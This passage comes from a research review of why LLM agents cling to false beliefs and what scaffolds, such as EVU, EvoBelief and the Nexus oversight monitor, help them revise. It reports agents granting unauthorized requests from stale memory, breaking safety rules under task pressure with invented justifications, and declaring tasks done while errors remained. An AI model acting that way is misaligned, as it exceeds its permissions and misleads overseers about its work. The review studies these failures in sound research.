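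Kwon also tested what happens when a true statement goes out of date. Two commercial memory products processed conversations in which Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products recorded it and the agent granted no unauthorized requests. If the change happened outside that conversation, the products kept her old role as a plain fact, and the agent granted 69% or 75% of the unauthorized requests, depending on the product.

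In those last cases, the correction had never reached the agent, so it wasn't resisting evidence. When Kwon gave models access to a reliable staff directory that contradicted the false memory, all three followed the directory. An agent that looks stubborn from outside may therefore drop its belief as soon as it receives the missing fact.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that agents could not correct a memory containing a wrong conclusion without its source, even when someone pointed out the error. Suppose an agent's notes say "total cost: £412" but omit the individual prices. If a user says that one price was wrong, the agent can tell that the total is wrong but can't recalculate it. Many models then confidently repeat a wrong figure instead of admitting that they don't know the right one. Storing the prices instead of the total would have taken similar space and avoided the problem.

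It is unclear how much damage summaries do overall. *CompAct-Bench* used tasks that the agent reliably solved before compaction and kept only about 10% of the context, so lost information probably explains most of the failures it found. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no alternative consistently beat the default summary on long benchmark tasks, not even saving the full earlier context to a file. Agents could reread much of what they needed from disk. Rereading would help an agent recover the contents of a program, but not a doubt it had expressed only in its reasoning.

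### What training may contribute

Training could produce belief inertia in several ways, but researchers have mostly proposed these without testing them. Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested that models snowball because training teaches them to continue a text consistently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* similarly suggests that a model that has learned to predict likely text will tend to follow an error-filled history with more errors. Neither study varied the training to check. The explanation is also incomplete, because reasoning models learn to predict text too, yet they ignored the planted mistakes in the running-total task. Their later training presumably taught them to work out each answer afresh.

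Rewarding agents only for finishing a task may also allow them to keep overlooking evidence. The household simulations that Wang and colleagues used give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that overlooks a knife on the table and finds another in a drawer earns the full reward, so training does little to discourage the oversight. Agents that learn by imitating expert runs may get little practice at noticing failed actions if nearly every action in those runs works.

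Both ideas are conjecture. As they would predict, Wang and colleagues found belief inertia in agents trained by imitation and in agents trained with rewards. But agents with no special training for the household also often ignored observations, so this training can't be the only cause.

Training can change how models revise their answers. When Park and colleagues told five models to judge from the remaining evidence, the models became only 3.2 points more likely to keep a justified answer. Further training on examples of the task raised this likelihood by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Models trained only on choosing candidates improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so most of the improvement didn't carry over. They may have learned the patterns of one test more than a general habit of weighing evidence. The result also doesn't show that ordinary training caused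 the original errors.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same agent tasks. One copy would earn a reward whenever it finished a task, and the other only if it finished without ignoring a result that contradicted its account. If the belief probe then found less inertia in the second copy on unfamiliar tasks, the usual reward for finishing would be at least partly responsible for the inertia.

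## Whether cognitive dissonance explains what agents do

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance would give an agent's excuses a motive, which is to relieve the discomfort of a contradiction. Some agents explain away contrary evidence much as people do, so it is tempting to infer that something similar happens inside them. The argument runs:

1. People reinterpret contrary evidence to reduce discomfort.
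2. Agents reinterpret contrary evidence in similar ways.
3. Similar behaviour is good evidence of a similar cause.
4. So agents probably reinterpret contrary evidence to reduce something like discomfort.

The conclusion doesn't require agents to have feelings, because an internal state they don't feel could lead them to reduce inconsistency, as discomfort does in people.

### Similar excuses, possibly different causes

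Agents sometimes behave as the argument assumes. The chemistry agent that blamed its simulator did much the same as the believers who blamed a slow clock. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested several models with prompts about cognitive dissonance and found that the models contradicted themselves and rationalized extensively. But when agents in failed runs didn't act on contrary evidence, they usually didn't mention it at all. Dissonance theory explains little in such cases, because dissonance arises only when someone notices a conflict.

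The step from similar behaviour to a similar cause is weaker still. Let E be an excuse, D a mechanism like dissonance, and T the reproduction of patterns learned from text. The excuse favours D over T by the ratio

P(E | D) / P(E | T).

A model that has read many chemists' remarks about imperfect simulations could easily write one itself, so this ratio may be close to 1. The same behaviour in a monkey would be better evidence, because a monkey can't have learned it by reading.

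Researchers therefore need results that separate three explanations:

- **Carry-over:** text in the context pushes later answers towards its content, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.
- **Imitation:** the model has learned how people behave after making a choice or a commitment, and does the same when a prompt describes such a situation.
- **Functional dissonance:** a contradiction changes some internal state, this state causes the model to reinterpret the evidence, and doing so changes the state back.

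Only functional dissonance would make Festinger's theory an explanation of what agents do.

### What the laboratory shows about people

In Festinger's theory, dissonance can arise between any two "elements of cognition". *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* notes that these include what people know about themselves, their behaviour and their surroundings. Festinger also thought that reality presses people to bring their beliefs into line with it, so someone can reduce dissonance by giving up the false belief. The theory needs further conditions, such as the five in *When Prophecy Fails*, to predict that a person will explain the evidence away instead.

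Most laboratory work on the theory has used a procedure called induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. In early experiments, researchers paid participants either a little or a lot to do this. The theory predicts that those paid a lot would feel less need to change their minds, because the money gave them a good reason for what they had done. Later researchers varied choice instead, reminding some participants that they could refuse and instructing the others to argue. They usually found that people moved further towards the position they had argued for when they felt they had chosen to do so.

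In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. A control group suggested other policies for their university to look into.

| What students did | Freedom to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
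|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, with the same reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The effect of choice was −0.03 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Arguing for the policy had a small effect (d = 0.26). The 1983 experiment that the researchers modeled theirs on had found a d of 2.40 with groups of ten people.

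Two psychologists objected that even the instructed students had felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. The objection is reasonable, because the students' rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and still claimed support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies. Most had fewer than 25 people per group, and none had preregistered its analysis.

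The replication also provides little evidence that discomfort caused the change. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, but among those with a choice, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the policy afterwards. If discomfort had produced the essay's effect, adjusting for it should have lowered the estimated effect, but the estimate rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points. These analyses were exploratory, and students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt the most discomfort and changed their views the least, so the results don't rule out discomfort as the cause.

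A 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper is more direct evidence for it. They gave people a harmless pill and told some it would make them tense. Those who could blame the pill for their tension changed their attitudes less. But the study also had only ten people per group.

The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Another rival, self-perception theory, holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* explains that this theory does not assume that people feel distress, and that it seems to work best when their attitudes are vague to begin with.

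Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one procedure. The students also saw no evidence against their beliefs, so the result doesn't bear directly on failed prophecies or failed software tests. But it weakens the best-known laboratory support for the claim that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

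Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested induced compliance on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their first experiment, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. The prompt offered a free choice between a positive and a negative essay but added that one kind would be more useful. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated, asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, and had it answer four questions about him on seven-point scales.

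The ratings moved towards whatever the model had written. Compared with the control, d was 2.16 after positive essays and 1.80 after negative ones.

The second experiment used 900 conversations. The prompt offered a choice in half of them and required a particular essay in the other half. Each shift below is the difference from the matching control group, measured in standard deviations of the model's overall rating and calculated from the published averages.

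| Essay | Shift without a choice | Shift with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

When the model had a choice, the shifts grew from d = 2.01 to 2.75 for positive essays and from d = 1.37 to 1.83 for negative ones. To check whether the model had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 to rate 600 of them. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the researchers also confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

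Lehr and colleagues call these effects far larger than those in people, but the comparison is misleading. Repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people, which makes d larger for the same shift in ratings. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one. The tuition-fee students' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a shift of that size among them would have given a d of roughly 0.8, which is still large but not unheard of.

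About three-quarters of the shift also occurred when GPT-4o had no choice. The researchers acknowledge that a "context window effect" may explain this part, since positive text about Putin makes more positive text likely. They argue that such an effect wouldn't depend on choice, and that the extra shift when GPT-4o had a choice therefore suggests "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood". They don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious.

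Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that everything a model does depends on its context window, so the context can't be a rival explanation to selfhood. They also repeated the first experiment three times, adding conversations in which the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The model's ratings of Putin still shifted in those conversations. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on the model writing the essay, but Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether the model had a choice, so they left the extra shift associated with choice unexplained. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

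Imitation could explain the extra shift. GPT-4o responded to choice as textbooks say people do, although the students in the large replication did not. Introductory psychology courses teach these experiments, so the model's training data probably contains many descriptions of them. The researchers also used a typical instruction from the human studies. Researchers could test this explanation by offering the choice in a form that no textbook describes.

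Dissonance theory also predicts more change when an essay goes against the writer's own view. Unless GPT-4o began close to neutral on Putin, either the positive or the negative essays should have created more conflict. But choice increased the shift by almost the same amount for both, 0.29 for positive essays and 0.27 for negative ones.

### Comparing people and agents element by element

Dissonance in a group like Dorothy Martin's involves several elements, and an agent might share only some of them. Each element has a possible counterpart in an agent, which would produce a result that we would not expect from carry-over alone.

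| Element in people | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Result that carry-over would not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A conclusion the agent has already stated | The same sentence influences the agent more if the agent wrote it than if a teammate did |
| Costly action | Steps and edits that rely on the conclusion | Belief is firmer after work that relied on the conclusion than after equally long work that only mentioned it |
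| Discomfort | An internal state that rises with contradiction and falls with reinterpretation | Suppressing the state makes the agent reinterpret less |
| Self-image | A description of the agent, or its record of its own work | The agent defends flattering accounts more than equally well-supported unflattering ones |
| Social support | Agreement from other agents | Five agents who repeat a claim have more influence than five copies of it in a log |
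| Recruitment | Unrequested attempts to persuade others | These attempts increase after a contradiction but not after other surprises |

Some of these results could still come from imitation, because a label such as "you wrote this" is itself text. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to see an option more favourably after choosing it. In the paper's main test, one agent chose between two candidates, and a second agent then described some neutral characteristics of each. GPT-4o scored the descriptions from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive).

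When the prompt used the words "was chosen", the chosen candidate scored 2.3 on average and the rejected one −1.6, a gap of 3.9 points. When it used "was chosen by you", the scores were 3.5 and −2.3, a gap of 5.8. The gap was 4.3 among 284 people who took a similar test. But the agent writing the descriptions had not made the choice, so adding "by you" widened the gap without any real commitment.

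In another test, the models chose between options and later had to recall which features belonged to which option. They tended to attribute positive features to the options they had chosen. GPT models also tended to attribute negative features to those options. A motive to feel good about a choice would not produce this second error, but a tendency to associate every feature with the most prominent option might. Larger models generally showed less bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in the recall test.

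The effect of earlier effort is harder to test, because an agent can have good reason to continue. An agent with five steps left may do better to finish a doubtful repair than to start again, even if it no longer believes its diagnosis. A test would have to measure the agent's belief separately from its actions. None of the experiments so far has isolated the effect of earlier effort in this way.

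For discomfort, the best candidate that researchers have measured is uncertainty. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use "cognitive dissonance" to mean simply that a model receives input that disagrees with its earlier output. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented a counter-claim. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (1) to the World Health Organization (4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (1) to a large randomized trial (4). Their measure of how easily a model changes its answer is

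TE = d × (new rating − old rating) / (authority × evidence),

where d is +1 or −1, chosen so that movement towards the counter-claim is positive. If a model moves three points because of a WHO trial, TE is 3/16, or about 0.19. If it moves three points because of a Reddit user's pilot study, TE is 3.

The models mostly kept their correct answers when the counter-claim was clearly false, but gave way more often when it was exaggerated. None of them consistently reacted as *When Prophecy Fails* would lead one to expect, by becoming more certain of its original view.

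The researchers could inspect the internal probabilities of two models. In Qwen3.5-9B, larger rating changes correlated with a larger gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty (correlation 0.18). In Llama-3.3-70B, they correlated with a larger change in how evenly the model spread its probability over the seven ratings (correlation 0.19). Each correlation accounts for only 3–4% of the variation, and neither measure was significant in the other model. A change of answer will often alter the spread of probability too, so the uncertainty may be a by-product of the change. As Qi and Lerman say, only an intervention on the internal state, comparable to Zanna and Cooper's pill, could show that it causes anything.

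What an agent reads about itself can affect its reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a study of models told to adopt a persona, found that the persona of a physically disabled person lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 33% compared with that of an able-bodied person. The models it tested are now very old, but the study shows that a persona can change the answers to unrelated questions. Models with the disabled persona did worse because they acted on a false and unflattering stereotype, which is different from defending a self-image. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise held on to the story that it had hallucinated, although the truth made it look better.

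People are sensitive to wording too, so this sensitivity doesn't by itself set models apart. Hagège, Chammat and colleagues found in *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (2018) that quotations praising coherence or incoherence changed how much people's preferences shifted after a choice. The shift occurred only for choices that people correctly remembered. An agent also can't be influenced by a choice that has left no trace in its context, though this follows from how the software works.

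Agents influence one another. Opus 4.5 accepted a false report from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, wrong majorities often overrode a correct minority. But agreement can be evidence that a claim is true, since five agents that check it independently are more reliable than one. A test of social support would therefore have to tell the agent that the other agents copied the claim without checking it.

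Recruitment has the least support. None of the agent studies described here counted unrequested attempts to persuade others before and after a contradiction. Opus 4.5 did alert its teammates, but it was warning them about its own supposed mistake, and reporting to teammates was part of its job. The claim that failed prophecies make people recruit harder is doubtful, so the lack of a counterpart in agents is weak evidence about whether dissonance theory applies to them.

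### Party loyalty and pressure to finish

If models had absorbed human motives from text, they might also reason towards the conclusions people want. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political opinion studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, people agreed more with their own party's position on an energy law after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation. The researchers gave the models the same information and prompts, but no persona.

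The researchers then checked whether each model ranked the experimental conditions in the same order as people did, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest value for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were much lower. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons, and they excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from all of them.

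This counts against the idea that models automatically reproduce human motives. But a prompt that appeals to party loyalty may have no effect on a model without a persona, because the model has no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with assigned personalities showed biases that resemble motivated reasoning. Those studies may be closer to real agent work, since an agent's scaffold usually gives it a role and a goal. Imitation would still explain their results at least as well as dissonance, because the instructions supply the motive.

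An agent's goal could bias it more directly. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, define "agentic pressure" as the tension that arises when an agent can't finish its task within the rules. For example, an agent must get a traveller somewhere by a deadline, but a policy forbids flights and no other transport is fast enough. The correct response is to explain that the task is impossible. They report that agents under such pressure break safety rules to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning makes this worse because models construct justifications for doing so.

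In a preliminary study, travel-planning agents broke more rules when they ran for more than 50 steps or had unreliable tools. The increase was especially marked for explicit user requirements, such as a budget. Pressure isn't needed to explain this, because long histories and faulty tools also make agents less accurate in general. The impossible tasks are a better test because the rule itself prevents the agent from reaching the goal.

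Even so, breaking a rule differs from misreading evidence. An agent that books the forbidden flight and writes "the deadline makes this necessary" may understand the policy and be giving its real reason for breaking it, that the deadline mattered more. To test whether the goal distorts belief, researchers could ask copies of the agent whether the policy allows the flight. If the copies said "no" when there was another way to finish the task and "yes" when the flight was the only way, the goal would be affecting how the agent reads the policy.

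Jiang and Tang describe agentic pressure as a feature of the agent's situation, in which options shrink as the consequences of failure grow, rather than as an internal psychological state. They still compare the resulting justifications to human motivated reasoning. The comparison describes the behavior well, but an agent trained to complete tasks could behave this way without having any psychological discomfort to relieve.

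### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited, is another comparison from psychology that doesn't involve discomfort. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories of firefighters. Some read cases suggesting that people who like taking risks make better firefighters, and others read the opposite. The researchers then revealed that they had made the cases up. Many participants still believed in the relationship they had read about, and writing an explanation of it made the belief more persistent.

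A participant might have reasoned that risk-takers act quickly in a burning building, and someone in the other group could just as easily have reasoned that cautious firefighters avoid being trapped. Neither explanation depends on the invented cases, so participants would still have had a reason for their belief after the researchers withdrew them. Neither group had given up a job or made a public commitment for its belief, so participants had little discomfort to reduce.

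An agent can be in the same position. Suppose it reads a log that points to a slow database and writes that heavy traffic has probably used up the available connections. The user then says the log came from a different server. The agent has lost its only evidence, but the explanation is still in its context and still sounds plausible.

This account fits agents that are locked into a narrative better than dissonance does. It requires only that the agent have an explanation, and agents constantly write explanations down. It also applies when the narrative is unflattering to the agent, as when Opus 4.5 believed it had hallucinated.

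The fit is far from complete, though. Anderson and colleagues withdrew evidence, whereas an agent more often meets new evidence that contradicts its account. In most of Park and colleagues' tasks, models made the opposite error and gave up justified answers after the researchers withdrew some of the evidence. Those models mostly answered without explaining themselves, and writing an explanation might have made a difference. In the candidate task, it did help them keep justified answers, but perhaps only because they reasoned better.

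Perseverance is also easier than dissonance to test in agents, because researchers can control what the agent writes. They could give two groups of agents the misleading log, asking one group to explain why the database is slow and the other to summarize the log at the same length. They would then tell both groups that the log came from another server. Suppose 50% of the agents that explained the log still name the database as the cause, compared with 20% of those that summarized it. Either the act of explaining or the written explanation would account for the difference. To find out which, researchers could give some of the summarizing agents an explanation written by another agent. If about half of these agents also named the database, the text of the explanation would be enough to produce the effect, regardless of which agent wrote it.

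Neither cognitive dissonance nor belief perseverance explains why the agent keeps searching for a knife after reading the word "knife". It has no theory about the table to defend, and it never acknowledges a conflict.

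## What helps an agent give up a false account

An agent may overlook a knife because it expected not to find one, or simply because it failed to use the word "knife" in its input. These causes need different remedies, so a remedy that works is evidence about the cause. This evidence is often weaker than it looks, because most remedies change several things at once.

### Comparing the expected result with the actual one

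Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU) targets the false belief that an agent forms after acting but before it reads the result. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet expecting to find a mug, and the cabinet is empty. Under EVU, it would write something like this before choosing its next action:

1. **Estimate:** "I expected to find a mug in the cabinet."
2. **Verify:** "The cabinet is empty, which contradicts what I expected."
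3. **Update:** "I am at the cabinet and holding nothing. The mug is not here."

The updated description then replaces most of the older history in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested EVU on household tasks in ALFWorld and on simulated school science experiments in ScienceWorld. These are some of the success rates on tasks like those used in training.

| Agent | Tasks | Without EVU | With EVU |
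|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action | ALFWorld | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, acting without reasoning | ALFWorld | 50.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | ALFWorld | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | ScienceWorld | 19.9% | 49.0% |

The ALFWorld test has 140 tasks, so the improvement in the first row is one task. In the last row, the agent went from 30 of 151 tasks to 74. EVU helped most where the original agent was weak, so there is little reason to expect large gains with today's leading models.

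Extra thinking doesn't seem to explain why EVU helps. When told to reflect several times before acting, DeepSeek used more reasoning tokens than with EVU but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%). Having agents restate the latest observation also helped less than EVU, so EVU probably does more than draw attention to the result.

EVU's shorter history matters more than the comparison it requires. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, a Qwen2.5-3B agent trained with rewards succeeded 52.8% of the time without EVU and 70.8% with it. MEM1, a method that summarizes the history but doesn't require a comparison, reached 64.9%. If MEM1 used the same model and comparable training, summarizing alone would account for about two-thirds of the gain, and the comparison would add the other 6 points or so.

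Another problem is that, according to the paper's formula, the model writes its estimate of what it expected with the new observation already in the prompt. In the cases of neglect the researchers collected, writing the estimate moved the agents' measured beliefs towards the truth. If the agents had accurately stated their wrong expectations, those beliefs should have stayed wrong, so some of the estimates may have drawn on the new observation. A cleaner test would have the agent write its prediction before the software runs the action.

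### Looking for results that could prove the account wrong

EVU can't help an agent that never runs a test that could contradict its account. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to fix this in their number-rule game with two prompts adapted from studies of people. One, "Think-in-Opposites," tells the model to pick a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. After testing 8-10-12, for example, it might choose "even" and test 1-3-5.

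In "Dual-Goal", the model has to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a set that doesn't fit the original rule, DAX, is an example of MED. The averages below come from the published rates for each model.

| Prompt | Games won by models that reason first | Games won by models that answer directly |
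|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

The reasoning models therefore probably failed partly because they chose poor tests. The models that answered directly benefited much less, and Dual-Goal cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10% when the model ran without reasoning. Keeping track of two rules may have been too much for a model that couldn't work through them first.

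Models can also learn the habit. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-8B model on tests that Qwen3-32B had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate rose from 21% to 59% without any special prompt. They then tested models trained this way on a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% after training on its own Think-in-Opposites tests, but the original model reached 86% with the prompt. Qwen3-8B showed no clear improvement on the new puzzle.

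These prompts would help agents like those in the study of simulated organisms less, because those agents usually had the evidence they needed but often failed to work out what it meant.

### Keeping hypotheses in a separate record

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives each hypothesis its own entry in a permanent log instead of leaving it scattered through the agent's reasoning. The agent estimates the probability that each hypothesis is true and can change the estimate only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it sets the hypothesis aside and gives a reason.

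The researchers tested this on questions about why compounds prefer certain crystal structures. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58 and later lowered that to 0.18. Readers can see in the log which evidence caused each drop.

An agent with ordinary planning tools devoted 83% of its classified steps to tests and none to explicit belief updates. That comparison favours the protocol because only the protocol's agent had a tool for recording beliefs, and the planning agent may have changed its mind without writing down a new probability. There were only three runs of each kind, and the study didn't measure whether the protocol led to more correct answers.

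A computed result changes a hypothesis's probability only if the agent itself certifies the result as trustworthy. An agent could therefore protect a favourite hypothesis by refusing to certify a contrary result, though the refusal would be visible in the log. Weaker models sometimes didn't reach the certification step. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

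*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the decision to the model. Its system stores rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". A surprising result can suggest a rule but can't also confirm it. The rule may guide the agent only after it has enough independent support from different episodes, objects and tests. When counterexamples appear, the system narrows or suspends the rule, and it retires the rule once repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

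In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug but was standing at a countertop across the room from the fridge. An ordinary version of the agent predicted that "cool mug with fridge" would work, got the reply "Nothing happens", and never recovered within its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that the agent must be standing at the open fridge to cool something. It sent the agent there first, and the agent finished in ten decisions.

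Across 134 ALFWorld tasks, EvoBelief raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5% to 66.4% and that of GPT-5.4 from 44.8% to 76.1%. The comparison agents used the same models and prediction software but couldn't use learned rules. Some of this gain comes from knowing how the household works rather than from being willing to give up a false belief.

A second experiment tests that willingness more directly. In a small grid world, a blue key opened a door for 20 episodes, after which only a green key worked. Nobody told the agent about the change. In a control version, which the ordinary agent solved about half the time, EvoBelief succeeded in 83% of episodes before the switch and 78% after it. In two harder versions, it did at least as well after the switch as before. The old rule had been true and well supported, so this is good evidence that an agent can abandon an established belief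 when software tracks the evidence. The ordinary agent almost always failed in the harder versions, and EvoBelief did about as badly when it could not run experiments.

### Giving the critic its own evidence

A second agent that checks the first one's work can inherit its false premise. In the Alex Turner run, a critic that saw only the summary "I have asked Alex and am waiting" might have suggested sending a reminder.

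*Let It Go* proposes Nexus, an oversight system that separates the working agent from three other components. An Observer logs what the agent does. A WorldMap keeps a structured account of the outside situation. A Mentor looks for claims that don't match the evidence and intervenes when it finds signs of lock-in. With Nexus, the Observer could log the message's actual recipient, and the WorldMap could list the question to Alex as unsent. The Mentor would then have grounds to tell the agent to send it.

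The paper's preliminary results suggest that Nexus shortens the time agents spend on a wrong path and helps them recover. The design still fails if the Observer copies the agent's claims into its log as facts, because the Mentor would then work from the same premise. The Mentor must also act on what it finds, which the gym verifier failed to do.

Researchers could test whether separate evidence helps by giving the same critic the agent's summary in some runs and an independent log in others. If the critic caught as many errors with the summary as with the log, the benefit would come from having a second reader.

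### Can a scaffold repair the reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues are doubtful about remedies of this kind, writing that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures they found in scientific agents. In their statistical model, the language models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounts for only 1.5%.

In another experiment, they chose tasks on which agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, then placed steps from a successful or failed run in a new agent's history as though the agent had taken them itself. Some agents received the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

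In a machine-learning task with a known procedure, agents did better when given just one or two successful steps. In tasks that involved identifying molecules and dissolved metals, early steps helped little or not at all, and agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Late steps from failed runs cut success on these identification tasks to 12% or less.

The result is weaker evidence against scaffolds than it appears. The first step of a chemistry run may be a request for a spectrum that the new agent would have made anyway, and so help little. A nearly complete successful run may contain the answer. Providing either is unlike providing a tool that makes an agent compare its hypothesis with the evidence. The experiment also measured whether agents completed the task, not whether they revised a belief.

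The 1.5% figure comes from comparing only ReAct and simple tool calling. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test planners, explicit summaries or teams of agents, and that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve. EvoBelief is a much more elaborate scaffold around an unchanged model. On a simulated reactor problem, where the agent had to infer a law from its own measurements, EvoBelief with GPT-5.4 completed 10 of 12 standard cases and 7 of 12 harder ones, while ReAct completed none.

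That result counts against the broad claim that scaffolds can't repair scientific reasoning. But EvoBelief's software fits laws to the measurements and checks a prediction on a new sample before accepting a law, so it does some of the reasoning that Ríos-García and colleagues found missing. Their narrower conclusion, that switching between two simple scaffolds changes little, still holds.

The failed runs in the metal-identification task are also hard to interpret because tests use up a limited sample. The researchers repeated each inherited tool call in the live environment so that the agent would start from a consistent state. An agent that inherited a failed run could therefore have less solution left as well as a false hypothesis in its history, and either could lower its chances of success.

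### When the mistake is still in the world

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting false text from an agent's history helps it give up a false belief. They varied the history and the state of the world separately.

Their first experiment used planning tasks such as filling in a weekly schedule. They stopped an agent after it entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue for Thursday, and had another model take over. The wrong value stayed in place in every version, but the new model read one of four histories. The researchers then checked up to three entries that still needed the right value, usually including the mistake.

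| History given to the new model | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Mistake rewritten as a correct, completed action | 43.7% |

The rewritten history contained the right value but made the new model less likely to finish with correct entries. Plausibly, the model treated the Thursday entry as done and so did not revisit it. This can explain only part of the drop, because about two-thirds of it occurred in other entries.

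The truthful note helped mostly because it supplied the correct value. In a follow-up, a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect. A critic that only points out an error may therefore help little if the agent can't easily find the correct value.

The note also came from the user, whereas the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own. Models may pay more attention to a user's correction than to their own earlier actions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of telling the truth. It does show that a cleaner-looking history can leave the agent worse off.

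False confirmations occur even when researchers don't introduce them. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of the original planning runs, and in 393 of these (37%) the schedule still contained a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed as set. A summary that kept only the confirmation would pass the mistake on as completed work. Restoring the environment and the agent's history to the same earlier point would avoid this mismatch, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

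### The cost of giving up true beliefs

The second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues shows why doubt can be as harmful as confidence. They paused agents just after a database change in a simulation of everyday apps. They kept or undid the change, then gave the next model a message reporting either success or failure. They measured the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed.

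| Message | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered completion by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. The researchers repeated the test with six other models. In seven of the eight models, the effect of the message clearly depended on whether the change was really there.

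The false failure message affected Claude Sonnet 5 particularly badly. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, the model added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it received the true success message. If the row were a payment, the recipient would be paid twice. It was reasonable for the model to believe the message, which stated that no data had changed, but it could have checked for the row before adding another.

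These figures also show when general distrust would pay. Let q be the share of changes that didn't take effect. If the scaffold always reported success, agents would complete 28.5q + 48.8(1 − q) percent of tasks. If it always reported failure, they would complete 45.4q + 38.5(1 − q) percent. Distrust does better only when

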